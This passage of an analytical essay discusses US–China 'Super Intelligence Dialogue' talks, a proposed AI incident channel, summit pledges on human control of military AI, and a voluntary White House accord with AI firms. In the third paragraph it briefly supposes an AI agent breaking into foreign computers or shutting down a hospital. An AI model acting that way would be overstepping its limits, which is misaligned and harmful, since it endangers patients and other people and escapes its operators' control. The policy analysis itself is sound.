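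Mazarr can rely on fairly weak commitments because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment offers absolute dominance. Chinese experts mostly seem to share that view. If they are wrong and one country pulls far ahead within months, a promise not to bomb data centres would protect that country's project while it did so.

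### The US–China dialogue

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

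Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants reports of anything that affects nuclear command systems to reach the two countries' leaders quickly. Such reports could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, though a government that attacked deliberately could also use the channel to claim its attack was an accident.

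The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and reports him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese state news agency's account was vaguer, saying that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

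Even on Bessent's account, a president who personally ordered an AI-designed attack on China's nuclear forces would not violate the agreement. The two governments have announced no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the meeting. Chinese officials probably saw that restriction as better evidence of American intentions than anything said in Shenzhen.

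Patell and Guest still see some value in regular talks, which give each government fresh evidence about the other's aims and a place to negotiate stronger commitments later. The talks might also change how each side sees the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal and a hurried programme. Both hurry when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. When the risks look larger, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. Honest reports of accidents could move both governments towards seeing the risks as larger. An agreement to go more slowly would still not settle what the winner might do with its lead.

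### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington agreement, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

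These terms cover how companies supervise themselves. They are not a promise about how the American government will treat other countries, and a company could satisfy them while helping the government coerce a rival. Auditors might one day be able to confirm that a company had trained its models to refuse such work, but China would believe them only if they answered to somebody besides the companies and the White House.
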